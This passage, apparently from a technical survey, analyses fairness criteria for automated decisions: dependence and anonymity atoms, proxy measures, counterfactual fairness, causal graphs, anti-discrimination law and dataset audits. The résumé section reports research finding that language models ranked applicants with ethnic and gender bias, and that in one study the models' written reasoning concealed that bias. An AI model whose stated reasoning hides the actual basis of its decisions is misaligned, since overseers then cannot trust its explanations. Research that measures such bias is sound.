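| Does a given decision have a fair explanation? | in Σ₃ |
| Are all explanations of a given decision fair? | in Π₃ |
| Does every decision have a fair explanation? | in Π₄ |
| Are all explanations of every decision fair? | in Π₃ |

All rows except the first give upper bounds, so those problems may be easier than listed. Ignatiev and colleagues had placed the two questions about a given decision in coNP and Π₂ respectively, for the case without constraints. The questions about explanations generally need a solver for formulas that alternate "for every" and "there is", rather than a SAT solver.

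Cooper and Amgoud show that if an explanation only has to hold for the people on record, a program can test it in time proportional to the number of features times the square of the number of records. But such explanations can contradict each other outside the records. For example, given a table of mice and eagles, we might explain that a mouse is a mammal because it suckles its young and that an eagle is not because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations would classify it differently.

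Universal fairness may also be too strict. If the bank knows only postcode and sex, any rule that treats some applicants differently must separate postcode N from postcode S, and therefore men from women. Sex then explains every decision, so the only universally fair rules are to approve everyone or to refuse everyone. If the bank also knows income, lending to everyone with a high income is universally fair. Cooper and Bousdira acknowledge that universal fairness can be too strict, and let the choice between the two kinds of fairness depend on the application.

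They also consider protecting more features, such as maternity leave, but warn against protecting everything that a constraint connects to a protected feature. For example, only employed people can be on maternity leave, but this is no reason to protect employment status. One alternative is to draw a causal graph and protect whatever the original protected features influence, directly or indirectly. In the hostel example, sex influences where people live, so postcode would become protected.

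### Requiring that sex remain undetermined

In team logic, we can remedy this without explanations or a causal graph by also requiring that the permitted features do not determine the protected one. This requirement has to apply to every cell. Requiring only that =(A; S) be false would achieve little, because a single cell with both a man and a woman makes it false.

Väänänen (2022), in *An atom's worth of anonymity*, studies a suitable formula:

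A table satisfies the anonymity atom A Υ S if and only if, for every row s, the table has a row s′ such that s(A) = s′(A) and s(S) ≠ s′(S).

His purpose is privacy. In his example, six people have different surnames, but each combination of home town and salary belongs to two of them. Publishing town and salary therefore never reveals a surname with certainty. Galliani notes in *Strongly First Order Disjunctive Embedded Dependencies in Team Semantics* (2025) that logicians also call this property "non-dependence". *The flattening operator in team-based logics* (2025) gives a third name, "afunctional dependence", from a 1989 work.

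As a fairness condition, the anonymity atom requires every cell to contain at least two different protected values. Together with =(A; D), it guarantees that everyone in the table has a counterpart with the same permitted features, a different protected value and the same decision. The bank's table fails one condition or the other:

| Permitted features | =(A; decision) | A Υ sex |
|---|---|---|
| income, arrears | false | true |
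| postcode | false | false |
| income, arrears, postcode | true | false |
| applicant number | true | false |

The bank cannot satisfy both atoms by choosing different permitted features. Any list that includes postcode, sex or applicant number makes the anonymity atom false, and any list that includes none of them makes the dependence atom false.

The two atoms also exclude every rule based on sex alone, except one that treats everyone the same. Such a rule gives all men one decision and all women one decision. The anonymity atom requires every cell to contain both a man and a woman, and the dependence atom requires them to get the same decision, so all men and women must get the same decision.

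Adding permitted features can make a false dependence atom true, but it can never make a false anonymity atom true, so a bank can no longer pass simply by lengthening its list. The auditor has to test the whole list against sex, because features that each satisfy anonymity separately can fail it together. In the hostel with two buildings, each building houses both sexes and so does each floor number, but at least one combination of building and floor houses only one sex. Anonymity is also not transitive. Among the eight applicants, each postcode includes people with different arrears values, and each arrears value includes both sexes, yet postcode determines sex.

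The whole feature space always satisfies the anonymity atom, because it pairs every combination of permitted values with every protected value. The auditor must therefore test the atom on the allowed combinations or the records. Suppose sex has two recorded values and every feature is either permitted or protected. On the allowed combinations, the atom then means that both sexes can have every possible combination of permitted values. Cooper and Bousdira's theorem requires this absence of linking constraints, so a classifier that satisfies both atoms is universally fair. On the records, the anonymity atom can fail just because someone did not apply, since it is not downward closed and removing records can make it fail. Without applicant 1, for example, applicant 2 has no male counterpart.

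The remedy also excludes some rules that seem fair, because it tests only the permitted features and not how the classifier uses them. In the adoption example, if both parents match the child, they must match each other. The anonymity atom is therefore false for the "either" rule, although that rule is universally fair. A clinic that offers antenatal scans to pregnant patients would fail for the same reason if all its pregnant patients were recorded as women.

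The anonymity atom can be true even when a permitted feature is a nearly perfect proxy for the protected one. Suppose 1,000 men and one woman live in postcode N, and 1,000 women and one man live in postcode S. Postcode is the only permitted feature, and the bank lends to everyone in N and nobody in S. The dependence atom is true because everyone in a postcode gets the same decision, and the anonymity atom is true because each postcode has residents of both sexes. Yet the bank approves 99.9 per cent of men and 0.1 per cent of women. A rule of lending to all men and no women would give a different decision for only two of the 2,002 people.

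Väänänen calls this an "extremely weak form of anonymity" and defines a stronger atom that requires at least k different values in every cell. The stronger atom can help with a protected feature such as race. If some neighbourhoods contain only two racial groups and the rest contain only two others, the original atom is true, but the stronger atom with k = 3 is false. For a feature with two values, k cannot usefully exceed 2, and with k = 2 the stronger atom is the same as the original. Excluding the bank's rule would require a measure of how well postcode predicts sex, because both atoms ignore how many people of each sex live in each postcode.

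## Permitted features that are correlated with the protected one

Few features predict sex as well as the postcodes in the last example, but many predict it better than chance. Income does so wherever men earn more than women on average. Such a feature is a partial proxy, and a bank can rely on it heavily without violating the dependence atom. The atom is true whenever the decisions are a function of the permitted features, regardless of which function it is or why the bank chose it.

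Suppose a bank permits the use of years of unbroken employment as a feature and lends to anyone with at least ten. It may have chosen ten because people with that record usually repay, or because the limit excludes many women who took time off to raise children. The decisions are the same in both cases, so =(years employed; decision) is true in both. A bank can also adopt such a rule unintentionally by training a classifier on records that are biased against women. Even if the classifier never receives anyone's sex, it can learn to give low scores to features that are more common among women.

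### Measuring a partial proxy

We can measure a partial proxy by training a second model to predict the protected feature from the permitted ones. If we pick one man and one woman at random, the model's AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it rates the man as more likely to be male, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that the features separate the sexes completely. For the 2,002 people in the last example, postcode has an AUC of 0.999.

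Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the AUC on datasets that are popular in fairness research, then tested how much harm biased records do. In the training data, they changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes, such as a high income or a diagnosis that leads to treatment, to negative, and they tested the resulting classifiers on unaltered records. The gaps below are differences between the two groups in the share of truly positive cases that the classifier found.

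| Data | Protected feature | AUC | Gap with original records | Gap with all positive outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Income | gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Credit risk | age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending | ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Employment | ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

None of these classifiers received the protected feature, so each satisfied the atom that permits all its inputs. The classifiers reproduced most of the bias in the records when their inputs predicted the protected feature well, but the gap barely changed when the inputs predicted it poorly. In the income data, the researchers removed the features most correlated with gender, one by one. As the AUC for predicting gender fell from 0.93 to 0.56, changing the outcomes had less and less effect.

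Ceccon and colleagues propose publishing the AUC in a "data bias profile", along with measures of how unequal the group sizes are and how biased the recorded outcomes are. A low AUC is reassuring only if the second model is flexible enough. In the hostel with two buildings, building and floor reveal sex only in combination, so a model that adds separate scores for each has an AUC of 0.5, while a small decision tree has an AUC of 1.

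Datta and colleagues use a measure that works in both directions. For a feature X and a protected feature S, the strength of the association is

1 − (H(X | S) + H(S | X)) / H(X, S).

Here H(X, S) is the entropy of the pair, the average number of bits needed to state both values. H(X | S) is the average number still needed to state X once S is known, and H(S | X) is the reverse. The measure is 1 if each feature determines the other and 0 if they are independent. For the 2,002 people it is about 0.98. If there were eight equally large hostels, four for men and four for women, the AUC would be 1 but this measure would be one third, because knowing a person's sex still leaves four possible hostels.

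A bank can still be caught despite the low value, because Datta and colleagues apply the measure to every intermediate step in a program. The step "lives in a men's hostel" has an association of 1 with sex, whichever hostel it is. They also measure each step's influence, which is the probability that a person's decision changes if we replace the step's result for that person with its result for another person chosen at random. In the bank's program that reads postcode instead of sex, the step "lives in N" can change the decision only for the quarter of applicants with a high income and arrears. The replacement changes the step's result half the time, so its influence is one eighth.

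A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if at least one step has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ. This definition can reveal discrimination that a bank tries to hide. In one of the paper's examples, a bank uses zip codes to favour white applicants, and hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in one and will probably decline. If zip code and interest are permitted, the dependence atom is true, but the step that sorts zip codes by race still has a strong association and some influence. But the definition can miss a program that spreads a proxy over many steps, each with an influence below δ.

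### Counterfactual fairness

A paired query changes an applicant's sex and keeps the permitted features fixed. But if a female applicant had been a man, her income and postcode might also have been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) therefore compares the decision a person received with the one they would have received if their sex had been different and these features had changed accordingly.

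This requires a causal model, which gives a formula for each feature in terms of other features and of background variables. The background variables stand for whatever the model does not explain, such as talent or luck. The comparison then has four steps:

1. Infer the person's background variables from their actual features.
2. Change the protected feature.
3. Recalculate every feature that depends on it, keeping the background variables the same.
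4. Run the classifier on the result.

Write D(g) for the decision when the protected feature is g and the other features have been recalculated. In the notation of Teuber and Beckert, with u for the unprotected features, a classifier is counterfactually fair if

Pr(D(g) = d | u, g) = Pr(D(g′) = d | u, g) for every decision d, all features u and any groups g and g′.

Both sides describe a person who actually belongs to group g, because the background variables have to fit that person's real features.

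Fairness spread is the average over the population of the largest difference in approval probability between any two groups. It extends to this setting if we compare the groups at each combination of background variables instead of unprotected values. For a deterministic yes-or-no rule, it equals the share of people whose decision would change if they were in some other group. Teuber and Beckert prove that it is zero exactly when the rule is counterfactually fair.

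A spread of zero is a dependence atom on a table that combines every set of background variables with every group, where the permitted columns are the background variables. A bank's records do not contain these variables, which makes the atom difficult to test in practice.

### Car insurance

Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also like red cars, but have no more accidents than anyone else. Charging by colour therefore penalises them for a preference unrelated to their risk.

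Teuber and Beckert adapt the example to gender and engine power. Their causal model is:

- Gender is 0 or 1, with equal probability.
- Aggressiveness is a number between 0 and 1, all equally likely.
- Engine power = 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness.
- Accident risk = 20 × aggressiveness.

The insurer wants to raise the premium if the risk is above 12, but cannot observe aggressiveness. Teuber and Beckert constructed two rules using regression on data sampled from the model. One uses engine power alone and raises the premium once power reaches about 5.6. The other uses engine power and gender.

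Let 1 stand for men. A man and a woman who both have an aggressiveness of 0.5 have the same accident risk, but his engine power is 7 and hers is 4. The rule based on engine power raises only his premium. It treats the sexes differently when aggressiveness is between about 0.32 and 0.70, three eighths of the range. Teuber and Beckert's tool, which works with whole numbers, gives a spread of 0.36.

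The other rule gives gender a negative weight about three times the size of the weight for engine power. This subtracts the 3 units of power that being male adds in the model. The result depends only on aggressiveness, so the rule is counterfactually fair, with a spread of zero. Kusner and colleagues show more generally that in a linear model of this kind, ordinary regression on both the protected feature and its proxy is counterfactually fair.

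If engine power is the only permitted feature, the results are reversed. The rule based on engine power satisfies =(engine power; premium). The other rule violates it, because a woman with an engine power of 6 pays the higher premium and a man with the same engine power does not. That rule satisfies =(aggressiveness; premium) instead. To make the premium depend only on aggressiveness, the insurer has to use gender to interpret engine power.

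In practice, an insurer would have to estimate such effects from data. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes counterfactual fairness as underexplored in the insurance industry and proposes a measure for it. The measure estimates how the premium would change with the protected feature in different groups of customers, then takes the median. The median can be zero even when the effects are large in almost half the groups, so the full distribution, which the paper also examines, is more informative.

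### Lending with postcode effects

Teuber and Beckert's lending example shows how much can depend on the causal model. The protected feature is age, divided into ten equally common groups, one for each decade. Income is a whole number from 0 to 9. Postcode is coded as a number from −3 to 3 for people under 60 and from −1 to 5 for those 60 and over. All values in each range are equally likely. The credit score is the sum of income and postcode.

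One lender requires the same minimum credit score from everyone (a threshold of 8 reproduces the published result). Another requires 6 from people under 60 and 8 from older people. If credit score is the sole permitted feature, only the first lender's rule satisfies the dependence atom, but its spread is larger, at 0.27 compared with 0.23 for the second.

The reason is that older people's postcodes are worth 2 points more on average. With a minimum of 8 for everyone, the lender approves 40 per cent of older applicants and 21 per cent of younger ones. Requiring 2 points more from older people cancels their advantage, and the lender approves 40 per cent of both groups.

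The second rule's spread is still not zero, because the model draws two separate postcodes for each person, one for each side of 60, and one draw can be favourable when the other is not. Suppose instead that each person has a single number from −3 to 3, and that being over 60 adds 2 to it. The distribution of every recorded feature stays the same, but the rule that uses age now has a spread of zero, and the rule that ignores it has a spread of 0.19. We couldn't tell from any data which model is right, because we never see the same applicant on both sides of 60 at once.

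The lender may also argue that postcode is a legitimate consideration, for example because the applicant's home secures the loan. In that case, Teuber and Beckert keep a person's postcode fixed when they change the person's age. The rule that ignores age then has a spread of zero, and the rule that uses age has a spread of 0.19, which is the share of people with a credit score of 6 or 7.

| Assumption | Spread if the rule ignores age | Spread if the rule uses age |
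|---|---|---|
| Credit score is independent of age | 0 | 0.20 |
| Age affects postcode, two draws per person | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Age affects postcode, one draw per person | 0.19 | 0 |
| Age affects postcode, postcode permitted | 0 | 0.19 |

Teuber and Beckert do not claim that the causal links in their examples exist. Whether the atom holds depends only on the credit score and the decision, so the result is the same in every row.

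### Résumés without names

Employers apply unawareness to text when they delete names and gender from résumés before a language model reads them. If all the remaining text is permitted, any deterministic model satisfies the atom, because the same text always produces the same output. A stricter specification permits only the applicant's qualifications. Researchers can test it by querying the model with pairs of résumés that have the same qualifications but differ elsewhere.

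Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, took 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, with no names on them, and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. When asked, language models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. (F1 combines the rates of missed and mistaken guesses, and 1 is perfect.) Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone, while its guesses about gender depended on activities, volunteering and hobbies.

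An employer could respond by deleting languages too. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 620 résumés that listed English as the only language but varied in their descriptions of community work, activities and interests. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7 per cent of the time. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, and their success rates ranged from 8.6 to 69 per cent when the clues were subtle. Grammar can also be a clue. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender was still recoverable from German résumés that language models had written from anonymised profiles, despite efforts to make them gender-neutral.

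A model that can infer someone's background may not use it to make decisions. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models by comparing résumés containing details that suggested the applicant's background with the same résumés without those details. On average, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. Résumés suggesting the applicant was a Chinese man ranked first most often, and those suggesting an Indian or Malay applicant tended to rank lowest. Asking the models to explain their choices widened the average gap slightly.

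In contrast, Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on scores. Any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. They also showed that the test can create apparent bias. When models had to choose one of two résumés, they selected minority applicants at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, but the difference disappeared when ties were allowed. Forced choice does not explain the gap that Tan and colleagues found, because their models could also declare a tie. The languages in Tan and colleagues' résumés may partly explain it.

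Small differences in scores can still matter if an employer considers only the top scorers. If the added details had no effect, all versions of a résumé would share the top score for every job. In Tan and colleagues' test, the average group reached the top score for only about 30 per cent of jobs, so the models often violated the atom that permits only qualifications. Most of this effect was not a difference between groups, though, since the best and worst groups were again only about 6 points apart.

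The direction of bias also varies. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that when prompts included realistic details about the employer, models favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. In one test they removed names and added membership of an alumni network, at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models' decisions still showed racial bias, which their written reasoning did not reveal.

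A college also carries information about prestige, so Karvonen and Marks tried to separate its effect from that of race. They used a different dataset to find a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to race, then shifted the activations to a neutral midpoint along that direction. This significantly reduced the bias in the college test, which suggests the models were responding at least partly to race. The method leaves the résumé unchanged but limits what the model can represent about the applicant.

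In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added male and female names to 2,484 anonymised résumés and asked five models to estimate salaries, each in the role of a regular recruiter and of a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The two versions also used different words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, so removing the names might not close the gap.

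A smaller test with 300 résumés and four models separated the effect of wording from that of names, titles and pronouns. The male wording raised the estimates in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised them in four of the eight, and accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap in those four. Removing names would therefore have left a substantial part of the gap. But real applicants choose their own words, and an employer could argue that "decisive" describes a relevant quality.

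In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) make this kind of judgement explicit by separating the paths through which a protected feature affects a résumé's score. Education and work experience form the "business necessity" path, while name and address form the "redlining" path. They used US population statistics to generate 60,800 résumés in which these features are related roughly as they are among real workers. They then estimated how the score would change if only the features on one path took the values they would have had for someone in another group.

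The result can depend on which path changes first, so Yu and colleagues average over both orders. The two path effects then add up to the whole indirect effect. If one group gained 3 points through education and lost 3 through names, the total would be zero, and a comparison of average scores would miss the effect of names. If a score satisfies the atom that permits only education and experience, the redlining effect and any direct effect are both zero, but the atom does not limit the business necessity effect.

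### Choosing the permitted features

A causal graph can help decide which features to permit. It has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The strictest rule permits only variables that cannot be reached from a protected feature by following the arrows. Cooper and Bousdira call this "fairness through causal independence". This condition is a dependence atom in which A may include unobserved variables, so the insurance rule based on engine power and gender satisfies it.

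This rule can leave a bank with very few features to use. If sex influences income and income influences arrears, the bank must not use either. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) therefore introduces resolving variables, which the protected feature influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some causal path from the protected feature reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. In the Berkeley admissions case, treating the choice of department as a resolving variable justifies the gap between men's and women's admission rates.

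If the bank treats income as a resolving variable, and sex affects arrears only through income, the bank can use both income and arrears. If lenders also record women's late payments more strictly than men's, sex affects arrears in a second way, which the bank would also have to justify.

Kilbertus and colleagues call this approach sceptical because it requires a justification for every influence of the protected feature. They contrast it with a benevolent approach, which accepts every influence except those that pass through a designated proxy, such as a name. A classifier avoids proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value, and letting the effects follow, would not change the distribution of its predictions.

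Deleting the proxy is enough if the proxy does not influence any other feature. Otherwise the classifier may need to use it. Suppose living in a good area adds 2,000 to a person's savings, and area is the proxy. A classifier that uses only savings preserves this advantage. It can remove the advantage by subtracting 2,000 from the savings of people in good areas, but then two people with equal savings may get different decisions, and =(savings; decision) is false. The gender correction in car insurance violates the atom for the same reason.

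All these rules need a causal graph, but people who disagree about a decision will often disagree about the graph too, and data cannot always settle the disagreement. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even if we know the full joint distribution of the features and outcomes and agree on the resolving variables, we cannot in general tell whether an optimal predictor shows unresolved discrimination.

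Suppose a town has a hospital and a mine. Every hospital worker lives near the hospital, every miner lives near the mine, and most miners are men. A bank treats occupation as a resolving variable and lends only to people who live near the mine. If people choose a job and then move close to it, sex affects area only through occupation, so there is no unresolved discrimination. If people grow up in an area and take the nearest job, sex is linked to area directly, so there is unresolved discrimination. The records are identical in both cases, and =(occupation; decision) is true in both.

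The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) likewise says that the need for a valid causal graph limits the use of resolving variables in practice. Even an undisputed graph would not show which influences are acceptable. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) argues that a decision can be fair even if a protected feature influences it through other variables, so counterfactual fairness is not necessary for fairness. Cooper and Bousdira leave the choice of resolving variables to experts in each field.

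An auditor can check the atom without a causal graph, which is a considerable advantage. But a bank can hardly defend its list of permitted features without some view of how sex affects them.

### US and EU law

The law also restricts the choice of features. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, the intentional use of a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers both in employment. As Yu and colleagues explain, a person claiming disparate impact must first show unequal outcomes. A common test is the four-fifths rule, under which it is a warning sign if a group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity.

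In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which Datta and colleagues cite, the company required a high-school diploma for certain jobs, although a diploma had little to do with how well people did them. The requirement disproportionately excluded black workers, and the US Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1971. If a diploma had been the only requirement and a permitted feature, the company's decisions would have satisfied the dependence atom.

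Federal enforcement has since narrowed. In April 2025, an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies. Workers can still bring such claims themselves under Title VII, which the order did not repeal. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has gone further and stopped using disparate impact.

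EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive (2000), direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts people of a certain origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directives on sex discrimination use similar definitions.

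| | US law | EU law | Dependence atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use of a protected trait | generally unlawful | generally unlawful | false on the feature space if the trait is not permitted and affects a decision |
| Use of a proxy | unlawful if intended as a substitute for the trait; otherwise judged by its effects, where disparate impact applies | may be direct discrimination if inextricably linked to the trait; otherwise judged by its effects | can be true if the proxy is permitted |
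| Unequal effects of a neutral rule | can be unlawful in employment without a business necessity; no longer a basis for the consumer bureau's lending cases | unlawful without an objective justification | no restriction |

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues note that the rules do not define how to do this in practice.

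In car insurance, EU law gives the same result as the atom. In its 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck down, with effect from December 2012, an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. An insurer therefore cannot use the counterfactually fair rule, which needs the customer's gender. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment allow insurers to base motor premiums on engine size, even though men on average drive more powerful cars.

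## Populations in which few people are comparable

The dependence atom compares only people who have the same values for all permitted features. Someone whose combination of permitted values is unique cannot belong to a violating pair, whatever the bank decides. If everyone's combination is unique, the atom is vacuously true of any decisions, including those of a bank that lends only to men.

If the records cover the whole population, how much we learn from a true atom depends on how many people share cells.

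### How much a true atom rules out

If applicants arrive one at a time, the atom restricts a decision only when an earlier applicant had the same permitted values, and the bank must then repeat its earlier decision. With n people in c cells, the atom leaves c decisions free and fixes the other n − c. Of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of approvals and refusals, 2ᶜ satisfy it. A bank that tossed a fair coin for each applicant would therefore pass with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻ᶜ.

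The eight applicants fall into four cells when income and arrears are permitted, so the coin-tossing bank passes one time in 16. If postcode is also permitted, each applicant has a separate cell, so the bank always passes.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of permitted features. Ten features with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If 10,000 applicants were assigned to these uniformly at random, about 99 per cent would be alone in their cell, and about 48 pairs would share one. Even among a million applicants, 39 per cent would be alone.

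Real people cluster more than this, because some values are common and many features are correlated. But real features often have far more than four values. *VeriX-Anon* (2026) cites the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, date of birth and sex uniquely identify 87 per cent of the US population.

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, counted repeated profiles in a popular dataset about 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company. Only 40 rows (0.57 per cent) duplicated another customer's features, so there were at most 40 repeated profiles, covering at most 80 customers. Eighteen of these profiles (at least 45 per cent) included both customers who left the company and customers who stayed. Violations can therefore be common among the few comparable people but very rare in the table as a whole.

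Database researchers have the same difficulty when they search for functional dependencies in data. According to *Strength Is Not Value* (2026), three measures of how nearly a dependency holds reach their maximum when no two rows agree on the determining columns. *Measuring Approximate Functional Dependencies* (2023) compared artificial tables with and without a real dependency as fewer and fewer values in those columns repeated. For seven measures, the scores of tables without a dependency rose towards those of tables with one. For two others, the scores of tables with a dependency fell towards zero, so in both cases the scores stopped distinguishing the two kinds of table.

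### Irrelevant features

Ignatiev and colleagues prove in Proposition 7 that adding irrelevant unprotected features can affect any criterion that satisfies their axioms and can tell datasets apart. Irrelevant features are those the model does not use, such as shoe size in a loan decision.

The proof starts from an earlier result that only one criterion satisfies the axioms. This criterion tests for dataset bias by comparing people with the same unprotected features. If a dataset is biased under this criterion, adding irrelevant features until no two people share all their unprotected features makes it unbiased under the same criterion. Irrelevant features can therefore change the result. Adding bank account numbers is enough, because no two clients share one.

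Ordinary features can also leave few people comparable. Twenty yes-or-no features are enough to give each of a million people a different profile, if the values are chosen for that purpose. If coin tosses set the values, 40 features leave, on average, fewer than one pair of them with the same profile.

The proof relies on the uniqueness result, so it needs the same extra premise, that adding records never removes bias. Without that premise, comparing men's and women's approval rates is a counterexample, because the comparison ignores all unprotected features and so irrelevant ones cannot affect it. The comparison remains usable when everyone's profile is unique, an advantage over any criterion that compares people within cells.

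The dependence atom avoids part of the problem because its truth depends only on the columns it names. The bank can record shoe sizes without affecting whether =(income, arrears; decision) holds, as long as it does not add shoe size to the permitted list.

On the feature space, even permitting an irrelevant feature is harmless. If the classifier ignores account numbers and the atom holds when account number is permitted along with A, then the atom also holds with A alone. For any two rows that agree on A, giving the second row the first one's account number doesn't change its decision, because the classifier ignores the number. The two rows then agree on every permitted feature, so they have the same decision. This argument fails on the records because they usually don't include the row with the changed account number.

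Ignatiev and colleagues leave the automatic detection of irrelevant features to future research. An auditor with access to the classifier can look for these features with paired queries. The records alone are less helpful, since a unique account number determines every past decision.

### Tests on four public datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues ran their test on four datasets that are common in fairness research:

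- COMPAS has records of 6,172 criminal defendants in the United States.
- The version of Adult that they used has 14,113 people from US census data.
- German credit has 1,000 borrowers from the 1970s.
- Ricci has 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, who took promotion exams in 2003.

COMPAS and Adult showed bias for every protected feature, whereas German credit and Ricci showed none.

Most of these results concern recorded outcomes rather than decisions. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021), the outcome column in COMPAS records whether a person reoffended within two years, and the one in Adult records income. The COMPAS result means that some people who had the same unprotected features but differed in race or sex also differed in whether they reoffended. A test of who reoffended cannot show how the COMPAS risk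 score treats anyone, although Ignatiev and colleagues take the result to confirm the score's known problems.

The result does restrict classifiers trained on the data. If two people differ only in protected features and have different outcomes, a classifier that reproduces both outcomes must use a protected feature. Ignatiev and colleagues calculate that a classifier ignoring the protected features can correctly predict at most 69.73 per cent of the COMPAS outcomes.

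The German credit and Ricci data may have passed because so few people in them are comparable. The number of distinct values in a single column limits how many people can be comparable. German credit has 921 different loan amounts among its 1,000 borrowers, according to OpenML, a public repository of datasets. That leaves 79 repeats, so at most 158 borrowers can share a loan amount. At least 842 have a unique loan amount, so they match nobody, whatever their other features. In OpenML's *ricci_vs_destefano* (2020), the 118 firefighters have 113 different combined exam scores, so at most ten share a score.

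COMPAS, by contrast, appears to allow at most 576 combinations of permitted feature values. Its 11 features became 46 yes-or-no columns in the encoding that Ignatiev and colleagues used. This fits one column for each of ten yes-or-no features and 36 for the number of earlier offences, which takes 36 values in a related dataset from OpenML (2019). Six of the yes-or-no features are protected. The remaining four and the number of offences give 36 × 2⁴ = 576 possible combinations.

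| Data | People | Combinations of unprotected values | People who share theirs with someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | at most 576 | at least 5,597 |
| German credit | 1,000 | at least 921 | at most 158 |
| Ricci | 118 | at least 113 | at most 10 |

The true numbers for German credit and Ricci are probably lower than these limits, because a counterpart must also match on every other unprotected feature. In German credit, these include loan length, which has 33 values.

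The encoding of Adult has 65 columns for 12 features, too few to give each age its own column, while the encoding of German credit has 1,073. So Adult, which failed, had coarse features, and German credit, which passed, kept nearly every loan amount separate. This doesn't prove that a lack of comparable people explains the two passes, but it makes them weak evidence of fairness.

The German credit data passed the test only because a violation requires two people whose protected features differ. Ignatiev and colleagues describe the data as inconsistent, meaning that at least two people have identical features, including protected ones, but different credit ratings. Any dependence atom whose permitted features come from the table is therefore false.

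Ricci's pass has a second explanation. The exam's pass mark was a combined score of 70 per cent, which *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) describes as a simple threshold classifier. The city discarded the results and promoted nobody, so the "promotion" column effectively records who passed the exam. The combined score determines this by rule, so the atom =(combined score; promotion) had to be true.

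The data alone would not have been convincing evidence that the exam scores determined the city's decisions. If the city had ignored the exams and tossed a coin for each firefighter, the atom would still have been true with probability 1/2⁵ = 1/32. We know the scores did determine the decisions because the exam had a pass mark.

### Coarser bands

An auditor can make more people comparable by replacing exact values with ranges. Privacy researchers use the same technique for k-anonymity, which requires every person in a dataset to share their identifying features with at least k − 1 others. *VeriX-Anon* describes how software broadens values until the dataset meets this requirement, and how this loses information. If ages 25, 27 and 63 all become "0 to 100", nobody can pick out the 63-year-old, but the ages are useless for analysis.

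Grouping values into bands can reveal a violation that a test on exact values misses. Suppose income is the only permitted feature, and a man who earns 41,200 gets a loan while a woman who earns 41,300 does not. With exact incomes, each is alone in a cell, so the atom is true. If incomes from 40,000 to 49,999 form one band, the two applicants share a cell and are a violating pair.

Bands can also create a violation even when the bank followed its rule. Suppose the bank lends to everyone who earns at least 45,000. It refuses an applicant who earns 42,000 and approves one who earns 48,000. They are in the same band, so they form a violating pair, although income alone determined both decisions. A boundary at 45,000 would have put them in different bands.

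An atom that holds with income bands also holds with exact incomes, because income determines the band and the band determines the decision. The converse can fail, so if an atom fails with bands, the auditor has to look at the violating pairs to see whether the rule legitimately separates them.

Anyone who has seen the decisions can also choose bands that hide a violation. A boundary at 41,250 separates the man who earns 41,200 from the woman who earns 41,300. The auditor should therefore set the bands before seeing the decisions, or take them from the bank's written lending rule.

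*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) reports how many records would have to be removed from real datasets so that no two people with almost identical features had different outcomes. Two of the datasets are versions of the same 41,188 records of a bank's marketing calls, where the outcome is whether the client opened an account. No records had to be removed from the version that keeps ten numerical features, but about 3 per cent had to be removed from the version with only yes-or-no features. The two versions may differ in other ways too, so banding may not explain the whole difference.

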